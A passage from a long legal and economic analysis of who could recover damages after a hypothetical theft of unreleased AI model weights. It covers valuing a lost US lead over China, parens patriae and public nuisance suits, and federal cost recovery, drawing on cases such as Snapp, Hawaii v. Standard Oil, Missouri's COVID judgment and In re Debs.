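Suppose the experts nevertheless agree that the theft shortened the United States' lead by four months. The research budgets and the monthly values in the table below are hypothetical.

One way to price a lost lead is to estimate the cost of rebuilding it. Suppose US developers spend $10 billion a month on research, and an extra $2 billion a month would make them 10% faster. They would gain a tenth of a month every month, so winning back four months would take 40 months and cost $80 billion. If the extra money made them only 5% faster, the cost would double. This method doesn't subtract the part of the spending that developers would earn back through better models.

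Rebuilding may also cost more than the lead is worth. In *Peevyhouse v. Garland Coal* (1962), a mining company broke its promise to restore a farm. The work would have cost about $29,000, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court awarded the owners only $300 because that was how much value the farm lost by not being restored.

Another method is to estimate what the rival saved. If Chinese developers would have spent $500 million a month for four months to reach the same level, they saved $2 billion. That is a fortieth of the rebuilding cost for the same four months, because this method measures China's gain rather than the US loss. The Second Circuit's objection in *Syntel* to avoided costs also applies here.

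Even China's savings are hard to estimate, because a rival that doesn't steal can still copy published ideas. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI also guesses that distillation could cut a rival's computing needs several-fold. If China could have caught up cheaply in these ways, the theft saved it little money, even if it saved a lot of time.

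The third method multiplies the months lost by a value per month:

| Months lost | At $1 billion a month | At $10 billion a month | At $50 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| 4 | $4 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| 6 | $6 billion | $60 billion | $300 billion |

Multiplying the months of lead lost by the value of each month is the most direct method, but the result depends mostly on the monthly value assumed. Changing the estimate of how much the theft shortened the lead from two months to six triples the result, while the range of assumed monthly values changes it by a factor of 50. Better tests of AI models might narrow the estimate of months lost, but they would do little to narrow the range of prices.

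The calculation also leaves out how long the lead stays shorter. If the lead shrinks by four months and recovers steadily over a year, it is two months shorter on average during that year. If it never recovers, it stays four months shorter every year. Over five years, the permanent loss adds up to ten times as much as the temporary one, although both begin as a four-month loss.

### Where a monthly value could come from

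Extra sales are the easiest part of a one-month lead to value, although the developers' own losses already include much of that money. The other benefits are military and diplomatic advantages, which have no market price. Economists sometimes use surveys to value such things.

They can also look at what a government gives up to protect its lead. In spring 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. At that rate, the loss would be $32 billion over a year. If a year of restrictions kept the lead one month longer than it would otherwise have been, the government was in effect willing to let US industry lose $32 billion in sales for that month. If they kept it four months longer, the implied price would be $8 billion a month.

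Nobody knows which number of months is right, and lost sales overstate the cost because Nvidia also avoids the expense of making the chips. The policy also changed soon afterward, when President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. He may have valued the lead less than earlier officials did, or he may have doubted that the restrictions protected it. Either way, a court could not derive a stable price for the lead from the policy.

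### The IP Commission's $600 billion

The highest monthly value in the table, $50 billion, equals $600 billion a year, which is also the best-known figure for what the United States loses to all intellectual property theft. That figure comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China.

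In 2013 the commission put the annual loss at more than $300 billion, roughly the value of US exports to Asia. In 2017 it gave a range of $225 billion to $600 billion, which it reached by adding three parts:

| Part of the estimate | Annual loss | How the commission estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | It assumed that a fifth of the fakes replaced a genuine sale |
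| Pirated software | $18 billion | It assumed a loss of 0.1% of US economic output |
| Stolen trade secrets | $180 billion to $540 billion | It took 1% to 3% of US economic output |

Trade secrets make up about 80% of the low total and over 90% of the high one, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumption of 1% to 3%. The commission took that range from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade. The study relied on estimates for other hidden activities, such as tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking, rather than on a total of known thefts. It inferred that trade-secret theft was probably of a similar size.

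The economist Stephen Roach, a former chairman of Morgan Stanley Asia, has criticized this reasoning, and he seems right. The size of the drug trade is not evidence of how many secrets thieves take from US companies, let alone what those secrets are worth. Companies hide thefts or never notice them, so a count of known cases would be far too low. That is the defense of the method, but it is a reason to call the total unknown.

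Older estimates had similar problems. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined three widely quoted government figures for losses from counterfeiting and could not trace any of them to an underlying study.

The number has also changed meaning as people repeated it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, attributes to the FBI an estimate that Chinese theft and espionage cost US companies nearly $600 billion a year. In the commission's report, $600 billion was the top of a range and covered thieves from every country.

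Even a sound national total would help little in a case about one theft, because a court could not tell from it whether a frontier model accounted for a thousandth of the loss or a tenth. The commission also was not trying to value a lead over another country.

### Why the loss may be smaller than it looks

A thief needs chips to run the model. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis estimating that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China had 14%. With the same model but about a fifth of the computing power, China could run far fewer copies or serve far fewer customers. This limit matters less to a foreign intelligence service that wants the model for hacking a few important targets.

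Stolen models also become outdated quickly. If a stolen model scores 8 points higher on Epoch's index than China's best model, and Chinese models improve by 14 points a year, China would have matched it in about seven months without the theft. To stay ahead of where it would otherwise have been after that, China would have to use the stolen model to build better ones or steal again.

Open-weight models make each month of lead less valuable commercially. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that if open models come close to the best ones within a few quarters, parts of the model market are becoming a commodity business. Companies would then earn more of their profit from products built on the models. Stout also points out that export controls at best buy time, and that their value depends on how the United States uses that time. The value of a lead also depends on how it is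 used, since four months of exclusive access might have gained US agencies nothing if they would have taken a year to adopt the new model.

### Why it may be larger

These arguments are weakest for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, the kind Banerjee thought a thief might use to overtake its developer. There is now better evidence that AI's help with research matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from that help.

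If a stolen model made a rival's research 30% faster for ten months, the rival would do 13 months' work in that time and gain three months. If the model doubled the rival's speed, the gain would be ten months, more than the average US lead since 2023. The gain could last after the model was out of date, because the rival would keep what it had learned.

The larger figure is probably too high for China today. METR measured a company with plenty of chips, and Epoch AI notes that AI developers use most of their computing power for experiments. A model that generates twice as many good ideas for experiments is less useful to a laboratory that lacks the computing power to run them. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

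A theft before release makes the loss larger, and in our scenario it added to the eight months. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the announcement. A spy who copied it that day would have gained those six weeks too.

A lead may also be valuable because it gives a country time to be careful. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want US companies to slow down so that safety research can catch up, and ask how large the gap would be if they did. A country with a seven-month lead could use three months for extra testing and still be ahead. If a theft shortened the lead by four months, the same pause would use up the rest. Companies might then skip the tests, and estimates of lost sales would not include the resulting harm.

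### Why tort law does not compensate it

Losing a national lead is a harm, but nobody has a legal right to be ahead. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and forced them to cut their fees from 40 pence a quarter to 12. The court dismissed the case because the rival had not violated any right of theirs, even though his competition had cost them money. Moonshot could likewise have lawfully erased the US lead by building a better model.

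Theft is not fair competition, but the right it violates belongs to the developer, who owned the secret. The rest of the country had an interest in the developer's success but owned no part of it. German law leads to the same result for a different reason. Its main negligence rule protects life, body, health, freedom, property and similar rights, which do not include a national lead.

Governments are the obvious plaintiffs to sue on the country's behalf, but US courts have been wary of such claims. In *Hawaii v. Standard Oil* (1972), for example, the Supreme Court refused to let the state recover damages under federal antitrust law for harm to its general economy.

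Another objection, an economic one, is that one country's loss is partly another's gain. If the theft brings cheaper models to market, costing US developers $4 billion in profit but saving their US customers $3 billion, the country has lost only $1 billion. Customers abroad save money too, though a US court would have little reason to count that. The objection doesn't work for military advantage, where China's gain may itself be the harm to the United States.

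Much of the evidence would be secret. To prove what the lead was worth, the government might have to reveal what its agencies could do with the model and how it knew what the thief had done with the stolen copy. Since *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government has been able to withhold military secrets even from people with serious claims. In that case, the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash could not obtain the accident report.

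Secrecy can also prevent the government from collecting. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft and wanted about $1.35 billion back. The contractors blamed the government for not sharing what it knew about stealth technology, and the courts could not examine that defense without exposing secrets. The Supreme Court denied both the government's claim for repayment and the contractors' claim for further payment.

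Courts also avoid judging foreign policy. In 1998 the US government used missiles to destroy a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners sued, but in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical v. United States* (2010) a federal appeals court refused to decide whether the attack had been justified. A jury that had to price a lead over China would face similar questions, such as how likely a conflict is and whether the president would have used the advantage well.

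The missing right is the most important of these obstacles, because a plaintiff with no claim would lose even if the court could resolve the others. A lawsuit against a careless developer, unlike the one in *El-Shifa*, would not ask a court to condemn a military decision, and judges can sometimes review secret evidence in private.

### Responses that need no price

The government can respond to a lost lead without putting a value on it. Federal sentencing guidelines already do this in part by recommending a longer sentence if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government, on top of any increase for the victim's financial loss.

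The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what US companies may sell to it. According to Just Security, the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy. Meeting that standard is far easier than proving that a theft shortened the US lead by four months. A listing also suits this kind of theft, because a company that can't buy advanced chips has less use for a stolen model.

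The president can go further under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and block a company's property and its dealings with Americans. Just Security recommends building up to this gradually, so that Chinese developers have a reason to change their behavior. It recommends the 2022 law against significant trade-secret theft less strongly, because it is unclear whether a model's answers are trade secrets. A case about stolen weights would avoid most of that doubt, because developers normally keep weights confidential.

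Political support for sanctions grew during 2026. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract the abilities of US models, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). In July, after Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that distillation amounting to theft could lead to sanctions.

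Sanctions have drawbacks, so officials still have to decide roughly how much the lead matters to them. China could retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that US industry needs. Companies on the Entity List have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around it, and Chinese developers can rent computing power in other countries. Stout adds that listing a company does not stop anyone in the United States from downloading a free model it has published.

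None of these measures applies to the developer that guarded the weights badly. Sanctions target the thief and companies that use the stolen model, and they do not compensate the public for the lost lead. They may even help the careless developer by shutting a foreign competitor out of the market.

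## US states suing on behalf of their residents

Many of the gang's victims have losses too small to justify a lawsuit or too hard to trace to the theft. A US state can sue instead, because the law lets a government sue to protect its population as well as its own property. This power is called parens patriae, Latin for "parent of the country".

An attorney general, a US state's chief lawyer, can pay for experts that a small business can't afford and doesn't need to persuade a judge to certify a class. Causation may also be easier to prove. In the earlier example, the theft added 150 of the gang's 400 attacks, so none of the 400 victims could show that the theft had probably caused their loss. Suppose eight of those attacks hit one US state. If each had an independent 37.5% chance of being due to the theft, there is about a 98% chance that the theft caused at least one, and the expected number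 is three. The attorney general could therefore show that the theft had almost certainly harmed residents, without knowing which ones. A court might still demand proof for each attack before awarding money.

### The test from *Snapp*

The US Supreme Court set out what a government must show to sue on behalf of its residents in *Alfred L. Snapp & Son, Inc. v. Puerto Rico* (1982). Federal law required apple growers to offer jobs to US workers before hiring foreigners. Virginia growers had 787 openings for the 1978 harvest, and Puerto Rico alleged that they turned Puerto Ricans away or quickly fired them in favor of Jamaicans. Fewer than 30 of the 420 Puerto Ricans who reached Virginia's orchards still had work three weeks later. The trial judge dismissed the suit because 787 temporary jobs meant little to a population of almost 3 million. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed, treating Puerto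 Rico like a US state.

The state government needs an interest of its own, apart from those of particular private parties. If an attorney general sues the developer only to recover the ransom that one hospital chain paid, the claim belongs to the chain. The suit is stronger if the attacks left ambulances across the state with nowhere to take patients, because every resident depends on emergency care.

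The harm must also reach a substantial part of the population. The Court set no minimum share and said that indirect effects count. An attack on two hospitals might directly affect only a few thousand patients, but it also crowds neighboring hospitals and leads other people to put off treatment. A US state would probably fail this part of the test if the gang had locked only a furniture maker's files there. The developer could add that *Snapp* was about discrimination, which the Court thought harmful to all Puerto Ricans no matter how few jobs were at stake.

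Finally, the suit has to concern residents' health or well-being, including their economic well-being. This is the easiest requirement to meet, since the gang closes hospitals and stops businesses from trading. The Court suggested asking whether a state would be likely to address the injury by passing a law. Some US states have already passed AI safety laws, so the developer could hardly deny that a state would do so.

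### Why the capacity to sue is not enough

Puerto Rico asked the court to declare that the growers had broken the law and to order them to obey it in future, but it did not ask for damages. Parens patriae settles only whether a government may bring the case. The government also needs a cause of action, meaning a legal rule that the defendant broke and that the government may enforce. If it wants money, it needs a measure of damages too.

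Hawaii had the capacity to sue oil companies under antitrust law, which protects competition, but could not get the damages it wanted. It sought damages for overpaying for its own fuel and, separately, for harm to its "economy and prosperity", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in *State of Hawaii v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1969). The Supreme Court rejected the second claim in *Hawaii v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1972), holding that the federal statute on antitrust damages did not cover harm to a state's general economy. Much of that harm consists of losses to people and businesses who could sue for themselves, so the oil companies might have paid for the same losses twice. The same objection applies to our scenario, because any fall in a US state's output would largely consist of losses to its hospitals and shops.

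California brought a narrower claim in *State of California v. Frito-Lay Inc*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 1973. It sought damages for residents who had overpaid for snack foods, arguing that they could not practically sue one by one. The court agreed that the claim was quite different from Hawaii's, but still rejected it and left the matter to Congress.

In 1976, Congress passed a law that lets a state attorney general recover three times the losses that an antitrust violation caused to residents' property. *Hart-Scott-Rodino Parens Patriae History* (2018) lists both rulings in its account of the law's background. The law covers people but not businesses, lets residents opt out, and excludes money that a court has already awarded for the same injury. In price-fixing cases, the attorney general can estimate the total losses from a sample instead of proving every purchase.

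A law like this would help the victims of a stolen model, since it deals with small claims, statistical proof and double payment. But the existing law applies only to antitrust violations, and poor security for model weights is not one. An attorney general who sues the developer needs another cause of action.

### Missouri's judgment against China

Missouri's recent judgment of more than $24 billion against China shows how much can depend on the cause of action. The state sued China, its Communist Party and seven other Chinese bodies over COVID-19 in April 2020. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* explains that all four original claims were tort claims, including one for public nuisance. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments from most lawsuits in US courts. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the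 act barred every claim except the one that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment while hiding the danger. The court treated hoarding as a commercial activity, which the act does not protect, because a private company can also corner a market.

Missouri changed the legal basis of this claim from tort to antitrust law just before trial. That allowed the judge to triple the damages. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *State of Missouri v. People's Republic of China* (2025), calculated them as follows:

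| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tax revenue lost from 2020 to 2051 | $8.04 billion |
| Extra spending on protective equipment | $123 million |
| Total before tripling | $8.16 billion |
| Final judgment | $24.49 billion |

China never appeared in court, so nobody challenged Missouri's evidence. The tax figure was the lowest estimate from the state's own expert, an economist at the University of Missouri. Transnational Litigation Blog calls the damages calculations "fanciful" because the judgment does not explain how to separate the effects of hoarding from other causes, such as Missouri's late stay-at-home order. Missouri would have lost a great deal of tax revenue in the pandemic even if China had not bought any masks. The same problem arises in estimating the baseline after a theft of weights.

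The judge based the whole award on the Missouri government's own lost taxes and extra spending. None of it compensated residents for their losses, although Missouri had sued partly on their behalf and the judge found that it had also proved its case under the 1976 law. The tax claim is hard to reconcile with *Hawaii*, in which the Supreme Court refused damages for harm to the economy, because tax revenue falls when the economy shrinks. The judge did not discuss *Hawaii*, which any defendant who appeared would surely have raised.

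Mississippi won a similar case, *State of Mississippi v. People's Republic of China*, in November 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi awarded $25.1 billion, of which more than $20 billion was a penalty of $1,000 for each hoarded mask, glove or garment. The judge estimated the actual damages with the Missouri expert's method, which no opponent had tested. The two judgments that relied partly on it total almost $50 billion.

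Missouri does not appear to have collected anything by early December 2026. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) reports that Missouri asked the State Department in November 2025 to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants. Missouri has to complete this step before it can seize property. Even then, it can seize a foreign government's property only if the government used that property for the activity behind the claim. To seize China's US Treasury bonds, for example, Missouri would have to show that China had used them to hoard masks.

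China's Hubei province has hired a US law firm to contest the judgment, as Wong (2026) reports in *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling*. In November a court in Wuhan took up a defamation case against Missouri and three of its current and former attorneys general. The plaintiffs, who include the city government and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, reportedly want about $53 billion, more than twice what Missouri won, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026). Experts quoted by the Salina Post (2025) warned that the countersuit could expose US assets abroad to retaliation.

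### Why a US state would sue the developer

A foreign intelligence service that stole weights would be harder to sue than China was over masks, because spying is not a commercial activity. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Qatar was immune from an American businessman's claim that it had hacked his computers. A ransomware gang would have no immunity, but it would probably keep its money where a US court can't reach it.

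The developer has no immunity either, and its offices, bank accounts and customers are within reach of US courts. It can't ignore a lawsuit as China did, because the US state could win by default and seize its property. The developer is therefore the practical defendant, even though the spies and the gang are far more to blame.

A developer that appears in court will also contest every part of the state's case. Its lawyers would cross-examine the economist who forecast taxes to 2051, and its own experts would argue for a high baseline and point out that a comparable open-weight model appeared after eight months. A US state should therefore expect a much smaller award than Missouri's $24 billion, but even $100 million would be worth more if a solvent developer pays it and China never pays Missouri.

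Under the Missouri judgment, once a plaintiff has proved that the defendant is liable, the defendant bears the risk of uncertainty about the amount of damages, so a reasonable approximation is enough. An attorney general suing the developer could also rely on this principle if the experts disagreed about the cost of three attacks, but it would not help to prove that the theft had caused any of them.

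### Public nuisance and the opioid cases

The most likely claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. Typical examples are blocking a highway or polluting a river. Governments have long brought such suits for their residents. In *Snapp*, the Supreme Court described how Missouri sued in the early 1900s over sewage in the Mississippi, and how Georgia sued over fumes from a copper plant in Tennessee.

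A private plaintiff can usually sue for public nuisance only over an injury different in kind from everyone else's. Another reason the Manhattan delicatessen lost in *532 Madison* was that every business in the closed streets had suffered in the same way. An attorney general does not have to meet that requirement, and harm too widespread for private victims to sue over may support a government's claim.

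Opioid lawsuits have been the modern test of these claims. Thousands of state and local governments sued the companies that made, distributed and sold the painkillers, mostly for causing a public nuisance by flooding communities with them. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and three distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion, and opioid settlements now total more than $50 billion. The companies settled to avoid thousands of trials, so the settlements don't show that the governments were right about the law.

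The highest courts of Oklahoma and Ohio have rejected public nuisance claims over the sale of opioids. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed a judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million, holding that public nuisance does not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It reasoned that the company no longer controlled the drugs once it had sold them, and it feared that manufacturers would otherwise be liable for their products forever. In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished public nuisance claims over the sale of products. Two Ohio counties had won about $650 million from CVS, Walgreens and Walmart on such a claim.

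In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a broader view of public nuisance, holding that distributing opioids can be one under West Virginia law. The ruling revived a case in which the city of Huntington and the surrounding county seek about $2.5 billion from three distributors. West Virginia's highest court had declined to settle the question earlier that year. An attorney general's chances against an AI developer would therefore depend heavily on where the case was filed.

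The developer in our scenario is in some ways easier to sue than a drug company. The Ohio ruling and much of the Oklahoma one concern products that a company sold, but the developer had not released its model. If Ramakrishnan is right that this puts the theft outside products liability, it should also put the theft outside a rule like Ohio's. The state would argue that the developer kept something dangerous and let it escape, which is more like a chemical tank leaking than a company selling pills. The developer also still controlled the weights when it failed to protect them, whereas Johnson & Johnson had given up control of its drugs before the harm occurred.

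It is less clear which public right the developer interfered with. The Oklahoma court thought that opioids injured individual patients, not a right that everyone shares, and the developer would say the same of 400 separate ransomware attacks. In *City of Chicago v. Beretta* (2004), a case against gun makers and dealers, the Illinois Supreme Court doubted that the public has a general right to be free from the risk that some people will use lawful products to commit crimes. An attorney general would do better to point to a specific service that the whole community uses, such as emergency care or a water system.

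Lawsuits over car thefts are a closer comparison. Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without immobilizers, inexpensive devices that stop a thief from starting the engine. After social media videos showed how to steal the cars, thefts soared and some ended in fatal crashes. In 2023 a federal judge in California allowed 17 cities to proceed with most of their claims against the companies, even though thieves had stolen and crashed the cars. The ruling came early in the case, but it suggests that a theft need not defeat a nuisance claim if the defendant made stealing easy.

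### What is left to abate

The usual remedy for a public nuisance is abatement, in which the judge orders the defendant to end the nuisance or pay for ending it. The payment is based on the cost of repairing the harm that remains, unlike damages, which compensate for past losses. The $465 million in Oklahoma, for example, was the estimated cost of one year of programs such as addiction treatment.

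California's courts have allowed very large abatement orders. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld an order that three companies pay into a fund to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was harmful. A judge had set the fund at $1.15 billion. The appeals court limited it to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million.

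Nobody can recall or repair stolen weights, whereas lead paint can be removed, and Hyundai and Kia could offer owners a part that makes the ignition harder to break. A court could order the developer to help the police identify copies, but that would not end the danger if the thieves had already shared the model. It could also order better security for the developer's next model, which might prevent another theft but would do nothing about the copies already taken.

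The court could instead make the developer pay to protect the gang's likely targets. If a US state has 120 hospitals and each needs $200,000 of extra monitoring, the cost is $24 million. The developer would object that this treats the effects of the nuisance instead of ending it. The trial judge in the Huntington case made the same objection to a plan that would mostly have paid for addiction treatment, but the Fourth Circuit later reversed his judgment.

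A more serious problem is that lawsuits are slow. Abatement covers only the harm that remains when the judge makes the order, and the stolen copy gives the gang an advantage for eight months. Missouri waited almost five years for its judgment. After that long, anyone could have downloaded a better model for free, so taking away the gang's copy would make no difference. Opioid addiction, by contrast, can last for decades after a company stops the sales that caused it.

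Some effects of the theft could remain. The gang may be hiding in networks it has not yet attacked, or may have kept stolen passwords. An abatement fund could reasonably pay for finding these, but the amount would probably be modest.

A US state would get more from a preliminary injunction, an order that a judge can issue within days or weeks, while the case continues. The order might require the developer to warn hospitals and to tell software makers which flaws its model can find. The attorney general usually has to show first that the state is likely to win. That is difficult soon after a theft, when investigators may not yet know how the spies got in, and impossible if the developer has kept the theft secret.

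Even a government that wins at trial may get no abatement. In 2024 a Baltimore jury awarded the city $266 million against two opioid distributors. The judge cut the award to about $52 million the next year and refused the city's separate request for $5.2 billion in abatement.

### Double recovery and where the money goes

If a US state and its residents both sue, the developer could pay for the same loss twice. For example, a hospital might lose $5 million in an attack and recover it from the developer, and the attorney general might then include the same $5 million in a claim for damage to the health system. The 1976 antitrust law requires the court to deduct amounts already awarded for the same loss. In a public nuisance case, the judge would have to work out the overlap without guidance from a statute.

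Claims for lost taxes can also overlap with residents' claims. If the attacks cost residents $100 million in income taxed at 5%, the residents lose $95 million and their government loses $5 million. Unless the court accounts for the tax, the developer could pay the residents $100 million and the government $5 million, which is $5 million too much. It would overpay by far more if each US state followed Missouri in claiming three decades of taxes.

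A settlement with the government may not protect the developer from private claims. In *Satsky v. Paramount Communications* (1993), people living near a polluted mine in Colorado sued its owner after the state had settled with it. A federal appeals court held that the settlement barred claims over injuries shared by the whole public but not over the residents' own injuries. That seems fair to an injured patient, who had no say in the settlement. But a developer that still faces patients' lawsuits is less willing to pay the government much to settle.

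Money that a US state wins may never reach the people who were hurt. Under the 1976 law, the court must give residents a reasonable chance to claim a share, but it can treat the money as a penalty and let the state keep what is left. The 1998 tobacco settlement, worth about $206 billion over 25 years, did not require governments to spend the money on smoking or health, and they spent much of it on other things. The lawyers who negotiated the main opioid settlements tried to avoid the same outcome, and at least 85% of that money must go toward dealing with the epidemic.

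A similar rule after a theft of weights would probably direct the money to hospital security and emergency services. This would protect future patients, but a patient the gang had already injured would still have to sue the developer. The shop that lost a week's trade when its supplier's computers went down would probably get no money from either the state's suit or its own, though its supplier might become harder to attack.

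## Federal, local and foreign governments suing for their own losses

Ransomware can also cost a government money. In May 2019, it locked many of the city of Baltimore's computers. The city refused to pay the ransom of about $76,000, and its budget office put the cost of the attack at more than $18 million. About $10 million was for recovery, and the rest was lost or delayed revenue.

Suppose our gang locks a city's computers in the same week as a local hospital's. The city's bill might look like this, with hypothetical amounts:

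| The city's loss | Amount | Chance of recovery in a negligence suit |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring its own computers | $5 million | Good, if the court treats locked files as damaged property |
| Overtime for police and ambulance crews | $2 million | Poor in most US states |
| Better security than it had before | $3 million | Poor |
| Taxes lost because local businesses closed | $4 million | Poor |

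The city would probably recover $5 million of its $14 million. Compensatory damages do not usually cover improvements, and the lost taxes are pure economic loss. The city has a better claim to fees that its locked computers stopped it from collecting, but residents eventually pay many of those. If they pay $3 million in water bills six months late, the city loses only about $90,000 in interest at 6% a year.

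### *Standard Oil* and the soldier's hospital bill

The leading case on the federal government's own losses is *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1947). In February 1944, a Standard Oil truck hit a soldier named John Etzel in Los Angeles. The government spent $123.45 on his hospital care and paid him $69.31 in wages while he could not serve. After Etzel settled with the company for $300, the government sued to recover its $192.76. It won at trial but lost on appeal and again in the U.S. Supreme Court.

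The government had compared itself to a parent, who can recover the cost of an injured child's care. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the issue was federal finance, which is a matter for Congress. Unlike an ordinary litigant, the United States could create this liability itself at any time by passing a statute.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented. If Etzel had been a civilian, the company would have owed somebody the cost of his care, and Jackson saw no reason why Etzel's being a soldier should shift that cost to taxpayers. He pointed out that in 1935 an English court had let the Treasury recover the same kinds of expense.

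Jackson's view seems fairer for a hospital bill of $123.45, but the majority's is more persuasive for a stolen model. Federal spending after a major theft could range from FBI overtime to new computers at the Pentagon, and a judge would have no obvious way to limit which costs count. The government kept its rights as an owner under the decision. If the thieves damaged computers at a veterans' hospital, the United States could sue over them much as a private hospital could.

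### The Medical Care Recovery Act and the tobacco case

Congress took 15 years to respond. In 1960 the Comptroller General, who audits federal spending, reported that the government was failing to recover several million dollars a year in cases like Etzel's. The Medical Care Recovery Act of 1962 gave the government a right to recover the reasonable value of care it provides to people whom a third party has wrongfully injured. Congress did not extend that right to soldiers' pay until 1996.

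The act could help the federal government recover some of its costs after a theft of weights. Suppose an attack on a hospital delays a veteran's treatment, and the Department of Veterans Affairs then spends $400,000 on the resulting disability. The United States could claim that sum from the developer, but only if the developer is liable for the veteran's injury. The government would therefore need the same evidence of causation as the veteran.

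A federal court has ruled that the act does not cover Medicare, the insurance program for older people and the largest federal health program. In 1999 the government sued the tobacco industry, alleging that illnesses caused by smoking cost the government $20 billion a year. Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the claim under the act in *United States of America v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2000). She admitted that the act's wording might seem clear, since it covers care that the government pays for, but held that Congress had not meant it to cover Medicare or the health insurance of federal employees.

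Medicare did not exist in 1962, and although the employees' insurance did, nobody mentioned it when Congress was considering the act. In 1968, federal officials concluded that the act did not cover Medicare payments because they were insurance benefits. For 37 years, the government never tried to use the act in this way. Kessler found it inconceivable that officials could have had such a powerful legal tool for so long without anyone noticing.

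The government continued its suit under the federal racketeering statute. It sought $289 billion, according to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In 2005 an appeals court held that the statute did not allow the government to take the companies' past profits. Kessler ruled the next year that the companies had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish corrections, but did not require them to repay any of the health spending.

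Medicare can recover some money through its patients. If a patient settles with the developer for $2 million and Medicare has paid $150,000 for her treatment, Medicare can generally reclaim the $150,000 from the settlement, less a share of her legal costs. In *Philip Morris*, the government tried to use the statute that gives Medicare this right to sue the tobacco companies directly. Judge Kessler rejected the claim, partly because the complaint did not allege that the companies had a "self-insured plan". Congress broadened that term in 2003, but Medicare usually still has to wait until the patient wins or settles, and it gets nothing if she cannot prove that the theft caused her injury.

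### What an injunction could still achieve

The Supreme Court has been more generous when the government seeks a court order instead of money. In 1894 members of the American Railway Union refused to work on trains that carried Pullman sleeping cars, and much of the country's rail traffic stopped. The government obtained an injunction, and the union's leader, Eugene Debs, went to jail for six months for disobeying it. The Court upheld the injunction in *In re Debs* (1895), although no statute clearly authorized it.

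The Court relied partly on the government's property in the mail on the trains, but it did not want to rely on that alone. It held that the government can sue in its own courts without a financial interest if a wrong affects the public at large and concerns something the Constitution entrusts to the nation, such as interstate commerce. It compared the strike to a public nuisance that blocks a highway.

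*Debs* is an old and unpopular precedent. Teaching American History's *Urban Growth* recounts that Congress outlawed this kind of injunction against strikes in 1932. Courts have also resisted extending it. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court refused to let the Justice Department sue to stop police brutality without a statute authorizing the suit.

A theft of weights would be a fairly good case for using In re Debs, because attacks on hospitals across the country affect interstate commerce and foreign spies threaten national defense. But the strikers in Debs were still blocking trains when the government sued, whereas the developer's carelessness may be over. The Justice Department would do better to ask for an order about an ongoing problem, such as poor security around the developer's next model or a refusal to hand over records that could help trace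 the copies.

The government could also seek orders against people who hold a copy. If the thief had stored the weights with a US cloud company, a judge could order the company to freeze the account within hours. In 2011 a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop the malicious program. The department relied on statutes against fraud and wiretapping, so it might not need *Debs* to get similar orders against people holding stolen weights.

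Such orders are useful only while few copies exist. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

### Why cities cannot bill for the fire department

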